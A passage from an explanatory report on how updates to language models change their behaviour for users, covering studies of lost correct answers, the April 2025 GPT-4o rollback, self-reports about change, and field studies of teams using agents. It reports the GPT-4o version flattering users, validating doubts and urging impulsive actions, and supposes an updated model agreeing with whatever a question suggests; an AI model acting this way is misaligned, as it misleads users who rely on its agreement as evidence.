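Bansal and colleagues worked with small classifiers. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured the same kind of loss across successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as right if it matched a human assessor's. The researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model.

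The paper's text describes the losses as shares of the old model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures add up only if the losses are shares of all grades. The table's last column corrects for this using the average accuracy over the two datasets.

| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% | 37% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 59% | 46% | 62% |
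| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23% | 38% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 53% | 58% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 48% | 49% | 95% |

A newer and generally more capable model was sometimes much worse at this grading task with this prompt. The Llama update was a clear improvement overall, but the new model misgraded more than a quarter of the items the old one had graded correctly. Small updates within one generation of Gemini preserved most of the earlier model's correct grades.

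The prompt mattered as well. When the models answered a list of questions about each passage before grading it, the GPT update raised accuracy from 45% to 48%, but the new model still got wrong about a quarter of the grades that the old model had got right. An update's compatibility therefore depends on the task and the prompt, so a team can't look up one general figure for it.

These figures somewhat overstate the harm, since a grade of 2 instead of 3 counts as a complete loss. Chance may also account for some of the smallest changes. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found that overall accuracy hardly varied, but individual grades can still vary between runs.

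The researchers then had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning in cases that an older Gemini Flash version had graded correctly and a newer one had not. With the structured procedure, it classified 18% of these cases as ones where the new model assessed the passage soundly but gave a score that contradicted its assessment. In those cases, someone who read only the reasoning would have predicted the correct grade.

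Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found losses in other kinds of work. They studied five updates between open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released from 2023 to 2025. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old versions had solved. An old version of Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor named the howler monkey. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these failures. However, the models were small and answered without extended reasoning.

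### Two changes at OpenAI

A system's manner can change as well as the accuracy that benchmarks measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described this version as overly flattering or agreeable. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have dealt with three systems that behaved differently but had the same name.

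OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it now considers its release notes from that time not detailed enough. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the other results. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

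OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the model's flattery. One change added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, stored memories of the user made the flattery worse.

A team could no longer treat such a system's agreement as evidence. If Ruth had asked the system to confirm that it dropped the feed because of the delays, it would have been more likely to say yes, whether or not that was the reason.

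OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and try letting volunteers test some versions before release.

The second change began on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the revision organises the guidance around underlying values, such as faithfulness to human intent, so that models can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also changes some default behaviours, drops much of the detailed guidance on style and adds guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

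These changes could affect what Ruth expects of her system, but she can't tell when. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. The effect may also be modest, since the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI announced this update before much of the behaviour changed, unlike in April 2025, when the behaviour changed without an announcement.

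### Comparing the remedies

Providers and teams have five main ways to deal with such changes. The two experiments with people bear directly on only some of them.

| Remedy | Changes it can deal with | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how much an update changes | Weights | In Bansal and colleagues' game, compatible updates helped and incompatible ones did harm |
| Keep using a fixed version | Weights | Players whose partner never changed did better than those with an incompatible update |
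| Announce the differences | Weights, instructions, tools | Wang and Yin announced the update to everyone, so they had no unannounced one for comparison |
| Retest familiar cases | All five | Players relearned from feedback, but could not choose cases to retest |
| Ask the system how it has changed | Those that leave a record it can read | Neither experiment tried this |

It is up to the provider to limit how much the system changes. Besides the penalty for new errors, *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists methods such as training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, and keeping the old model so that software can choose between the two models' answers. Sheng and Lu tried a version of the last method, sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss in detail showed a clear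 net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because using the old model also loses some of the new model's improved answers. They chose the best warning signal for each example after seeing the results, which a working team could not do.

Keeping a fixed version lets a team decide when to relearn how the system behaves. Owen could delay the March update until after the flu season. But even with fixed weights, the system can change if someone edits its instructions or it accumulates memories. Going back to an old version after adapting to a new one can also introduce errors. In the study by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost correct grades on 7% of all the passages, while moving back lost them on 22%.

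An announcement helps only if it covers the cases people rely on. Being told that the model was "more accurate overall" would not have helped the doctor with elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues point out that an update can change a model's behaviour in arbitrarily many places, and that it is often impossible to summarise those changes in a form people can understand. The provider of Ruth's system knows nothing about pharmacy feeds, but it could still disclose general tendencies, such as a greater reluctance to discard data. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an article about Bansal and colleagues' research, suggests explaining changes only when full compatibility would reduce accuracy too much. Wang and Yin suggest highlighting what has changed in an explanation and giving the reason. But if people assume that a change is an improvement, an announcement may reassure them when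 they should be checking the system.

A team can retest familiar cases without the provider's help. *Alteron* (2026) does this for text classifiers by running every version on the same stored test set and comparing the outputs. In a preliminary evaluation, a new version could be better overall but fail more often on altered inputs that should have received the same decision as the originals.

Ruth could keep a file of past cases in which the system was right. If an update has a compatibility of 90% and losses are spread evenly,

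chance that n cases reveal at least one loss = 1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65% for ten cases and 88% for twenty. With a compatibility of 95%, twenty cases would reveal a loss only 64% of the time. Losses are often not spread evenly, so the file should concentrate on the cases where she and Owen accept the output without checking. For the doctor, that would mean elderly patients. Because answers vary, they should run each important case several times. If they go through the results together, both also learn what has changed and know that the other knows it.

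### Why a system is a poor witness to its own change

The simplest remedy would be for Ruth to ask the system in April, "Have you changed how you treat late feeds since February?" It would generate a fluent reply from its current weights and the text it was given. But the February model is no longer running, and the new one has no record of what the old one did unless someone supplies it. Sarkar's objection that a model has no access to the process behind its own output is stronger here, because an answer to Ruth's question would have to describe two processes.

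Even the new model's internal signals give little indication of what an update has broken. Sheng and Lu tested whether a low probability for the chosen answer could identify questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On a large multiple-choice test, one of these new errors, chosen at random, had a lower probability than another randomly chosen answer 59–63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model also gives low probabilities to its answers on questions that both versions get wrong, so a low probability alone does not indicate a change.

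The same signal did much better, at 82–85%, when Sheng and Lu looked only at questions the old version had answered correctly. The improvement came from having a record of the old version's answers. Researchers compute these probabilities rather than asking the model about itself, so they are only indirect evidence of what it would tell Ruth. Karvonen and colleagues' results showed that training does not automatically give a model better insight into its own behaviour.

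A change in a model can also distort its answers to questions about that change. A model that has become more agreeable may well confirm whatever the question suggests. For example, it may answer yes both when Ruth asks whether it has become stricter about late feeds and when Owen asks whether it has become more lenient.

The system would be more useful for comparing records. Ruth could give it February's recommendations and its new answers to the same cases, and ask it to list the differences. It might find that it used to drop a feed with four missing days and now keeps the feed and estimates the missing values. She and Owen could check that against the log in a minute, and Owen would know not to rush the next repair.

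## Field studies of teams working with language-model agents

Ruth and Owen can usefully compare February's recommendations with April's only if they still know what the records meant. Teams that use language-model agents, which carry out several steps of a job by themselves, often keep their goals, plans and decisions in files that the agents can also read. Researchers who observed and interviewed such teams found that members with the same files can still disagree about what to do next.

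### Three teams and their shared files

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied three groups for several months each, all in 2026.

| Group | Period | What the researchers collected |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific team working with large biological datasets (4 participants) | March to June | Two group interviews, four individual interviews, five observed working sessions, selected chats with an AI assistant |
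| Machine-learning research team (7 participants) | February to June | A workshop, seven interviews, a follow-up survey |
| The authors' own team | March to October | Their reflections and notes, meeting transcripts, the history of their shared files |

The scientific team kept its slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a repository called Common Context. Before an agent wrote analysis code, it asked the team questions one at a time. The answers went into a specification, a text file that set out the research questions, terms, constraints and decisions. The machine-learning team relied more on meetings, with quarterly objectives, two-week work plans and weekly discussions. The authors' repository, the Assembly, contained goals, specifications, instructions for agents and 186 meeting transcripts.

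### The same files, different conclusions

In one of the scientific team's sessions, three members gave three different answers to one question from the agent, although they all had access to Common Context. The question exposed the disagreement before anyone acted on it. The team settled such differences by talking, and members said they left these sessions with a common language. But the team never recorded much of that discussion in the prompt or the specification. Colleagues who later received the agent's code could often see what it did but not why the team wanted it that way.

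In the Assembly, the authors prepared for a meeting with an engineering group by writing a goal file, which said they would demonstrate their technology and explore working together. One agent helped turn this file into a specification, and another generated a presentation from it. Each file was good enough for the next step when someone used it, but people then kept revising the results, and the goal was out of date once the meeting was over. Across the Assembly, goals and specifications often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed in meetings and in chats with agents, yet the agents still consulted those files first. The chats never entered the repository, and there were too many transcripts for anyone to know which parts an agent was using.

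Everyone on the machine-learning team believed they were pursuing the team's written objectives, but members had different ideas of the priorities, the next steps or what would count as success. They often discovered these differences only at the next meeting. They reported that agents made the differences worse, because the team produced more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

None of these mismatches required a false explanation, because a reason that was accurate when written can mislead a later reader. The old memo in Ruth's project folder may be an example. Her predecessor could have been right at the time that the pharmacy data were worthless, but nothing in the folder shows whether they still are.

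### Building, acting, drifting and rebuilding

Lindley and colleagues describe the work of keeping a team's understanding usable as a cycle:

1. **Build.** People and agents establish enough understanding for the next step, for example by working through the agent's questions together.
2. **Act.** They act on it, which changes the situation that their files describe.
3. **Drift.** Their interpretations diverge. This does no harm if people simply know different things, but it becomes a problem when they expect incompatible actions from each other.
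4. **Rebuild.** They renew their understanding, as the machine-learning team did at its meetings.

The stages can overlap. Rebuilding doesn't require full agreement, and it may not always succeed. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated updating can increase divergence when an agent's own objectives and behaviour keep shifting, though they offer this as theory, not a field result.

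A team can't stop to rebuild before every step. Lindley and colleagues suggest rebuilding at "consequential moments", when people are about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would take a lot of work to undo or would spread to others. Likely signs are that the action is hard to reverse, responsibility is passing to someone else, or the team is committing to one interpretation. Ruth's request to Owen to fix the delays was such a moment, because it gave him two days of work based on one sentence.

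Several of their eight design implications concern explanation:

- Show whether a goal or decision is still current, what has changed since the team recorded it, and what material an agent is using.
- Store the reasons for a decision with it, but only those that someone would need later to assess it.
- Have agents ask about unclear goals and state their assumptions, mainly where the answer would change the next step.
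- Make clear who has to verify a result, and leave disagreements visible instead of silently settling them.

A useful record of Monday's recommendation might include the date, the model version, the delivery log and a condition for reconsidering, such as two weeks of on-time deliveries. The team would also need to mark the system's stated reason as unverified. If the memo was the real cause of the recommendation, a record without that mark would add a second misleading document to the folder, and later agents might treat the stated reason as an established fact.

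Lindley and colleagues proposed the framework based on these cases and earlier research. They have not tested it prospectively, for example by using it to prevent breakdowns in new teams. They studied themselves in one of the three cases and used AI tools to help analyse the data from the other two.

### Whether writing more down is enough

Even the agents do not reliably benefit from more documentation. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which giving coding agents files of background information made them more expensive to run without generally improving their success.

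People may also mark files in ways that only they understand. O'Brien (2026) observes in *Who is scientific code for?* that scientists are inventing their own conventions for distinguishing code that people should read from code that serves as context for agents, but never make these conventions explicit or share them. If Ruth did this, Owen could open every file and still not know which ones she expected him to read.

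In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, discussions and similar sources by software practitioners. They define cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between what people understand about their software and what they need to understand to work on it. The debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, and emerges when someone has to change or explain the code. Suggested remedies include making smaller changes, writing down the reasons for design decisions, and checking that people understand a change before they accept it.

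*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who accepted code because it worked, knowing they could not yet explain it. When it later failed, some asked an agent to find the fault. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Relying on tests can be a sensible way to save time, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

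These accounts can't show how common the problem is. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for people writing about a loss of understanding, so teams without the problem were unlikely to appear in their review.

### What people want explained

For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees, eight in technical jobs and five in non-technical jobs. All had built or experimented with tools in which several language-model agents pass work to each other. Participants compared these tools to a project team of specialists, the trades on a construction site, or the front and back office of a business.

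Comparing agents to a project team makes the division of labour easy to picture, but it can suggest that the agents are more reliable than they are. In a good project team, a reviewer catches an engineer's mistake, whereas participants described agents that built on each other's errors or got stuck in repetitive loops.

Participants particularly wanted to see the messages between agents, the information each agent had retrieved, and the reasons for its decisions, so that they could trace errors, verify answers and spot leaks of confidential data. Technical users preferred detailed control, while the others preferred guided steps and simpler oversight.

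Ordinary software can log the messages and the retrieved files, so only the reasons depend on what a model generates about itself. However, the participants only said that they wanted all three, and Lim and colleagues' experiment showed that the format people like best may not help them find errors. The participants had also used only prototypes or internal tools.

People who share an agent may not all learn the same things about it. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that Google researchers had placed in more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. The agent took part in group chats and could act without being asked, for example by filing a bug report or scheduling a meeting. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. The agent had trouble with the teams' unwritten practices. Users had no ready-made mental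 model of it, so each worked out individually what it was and how it should behave.

The agent also kept private conversations out of the group's context. This protected privacy, but a correction or explanation given in private would not reach the rest of the team unless someone passed it on.

### Who answers for the result

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) found that accountability strongly affected whether people were willing to use a language model at all. The researchers interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, 15 of them twice. Participants were generally comfortable using a model as a tool, where a person reviewed its suggestions before making the decision. They hesitated when it became more like a teammate that contributed to judgements, because it was unclear who was responsible for a mistake. One participant recalled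 that "it was hard to justify why the model did that".

Some teams narrowed the model's task or added reviews until a person was clearly in charge. If they could not make the model's role clear, they often decided against using it, even when they expected it to improve performance. Participants valued a model as a teammate in brainstorming, however, where its ideas were provisional and a person made the final judgement.

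Accountability therefore gives people a reason to want explanations they can defend to others. Ruth's manager would accept "The feed was late three weeks in a row" whether or not it was the real cause. A team under pressure to justify its decisions could collect plausible reasons instead of testing them.

The interviews may overstate how much accountability matters in everyday decisions, because the researchers' question guide covered who was responsible for the model's output. The researchers did not introduce the distinction between tools and teammates. Another limitation is that they used participants' accounts of past decisions and did not observe how much anyone relied on a model.

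In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), workers held their human colleagues partly responsible for explaining. They expected people who use AI to question its suggestions, be able to explain the resulting work, and give the next person what they need to understand it and judge its limits. By that standard, Ruth should have told Owen that the reason came only from the system and that she had not checked it.

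### Why these studies can't isolate the effect of explanations

The field studies show problems that would not appear in an hour-long experiment. Files go out of date over weeks, colleagues take over work without seeing the discussion behind it, and people are accountable to managers for a system's recommendations.

The studies can't show that explanations made coordination better or worse. The scientific team adopted its repository, specifications and question sessions together, and there was no similar team without them for comparison. If its members came to understand each other better, the cause could have been the agent's questions, the written answers or the time they spent talking. Teams that coordinate well may also be more willing to write things down.

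The evidence is also less varied than the number of studies suggests. Most participants worked at large technology companies. All 13 people in the study by Naik and colleagues worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. Lindley and Poelitz worked on both the framework and the tile-puzzle experiment on common ground, so the two are not fully independent.

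A team could run a fairer test on its own decisions. For each decision, it would toss a coin to decide whether the record included the system's reasons or only the decision and the supporting data. An uninvolved colleague would then read the record and say what the team should do next and what the system would recommend. The team could compare mistakes and time spent on rework between the two kinds of record. A larger trial would also need a way to find misunderstandings that nobody has noticed.

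### Finding mismatches in what people say

One approach is to look for mismatches in a team's conversation. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, tested this on 20 pairs of people playing a video game. In each pair, one player had descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The other had binoculars but no descriptions, so they had to talk. They played four levels of eight minutes each. A language model then used the transcripts to track what each player believed, wanted and had agreed to do, and looked for four kinds of mismatch:

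- an omission, where one player's picture lacks something that the other knows
- a contradiction, where one player believes something and the other believes the opposite
- a false belief, which conflicts with the known facts
- an unsupported belief, which nothing confirms or rules out

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found 1,447 mismatches, or about 18 per pair and level. Most were omissions. The average number of mismatches in a pair's first three levels correlated at 0.56 with the number in the fourth. They caution that this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more mismatches than others.

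The method was checked against performance in just two pairs. As expected, the pair with fewer mismatches scored higher for identifying targets, with 8 out of 19 points to the other pair's 5. But a random ranking of the two pairs would have been right half the time.

The detector's accuracy also matters. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, 2025) had earlier studied the same four kinds of mismatch by having models and people infer speakers' beliefs from six transcripts. Model judges compared these inferences with accounts by people who had also seen video of the task. A manual check of one dialogue found that 73–88% of the mismatches reported in the models' accounts were real, but only 52% of those reported in the accounts by people who had only the transcripts. Neither study included an AI teammate, so the method's accuracy for a team like Ruth's is unknown.

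### Asking each person separately

A transcript may contain no sign of a misunderstanding if everyone thinks they agree. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before fixing some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the manager meant an older program with a similar name.

In one method, a model reads a transcript and writes multiple-choice questions, which each team member answers alone. Different answers may indicate a disagreement. Jonker and colleagues define a shared mental model similarly, by comparing people's answers to the same questions.

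Liu and colleagues first tested the method on 300 artificial dialogues with planted disagreements. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of questions that expose a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements found. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 49.5%, and a small model trained for the task scored 51.8%. When GPT-5.4 also received the speakers' private goals and assumptions, its score rose to 82%. The main obstacle was therefore missing information, which a more capable model would not necessarily overcome.

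The trained model then wrote questions for 18 real meetings with 43 participants. It exposed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed were real and had not come up in discussion. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the human teams worked better afterwards, but the success rate of teams of AI agents on one set of group problems rose from 24.6% to 35.4%.

Ruth and Owen could try the method with one question: "If the pharmacy feed arrives on time next week, will the system recommend using it?" Both would answer yes, so the method would find no mismatch, even if they were about to learn from the memo that they were wrong.
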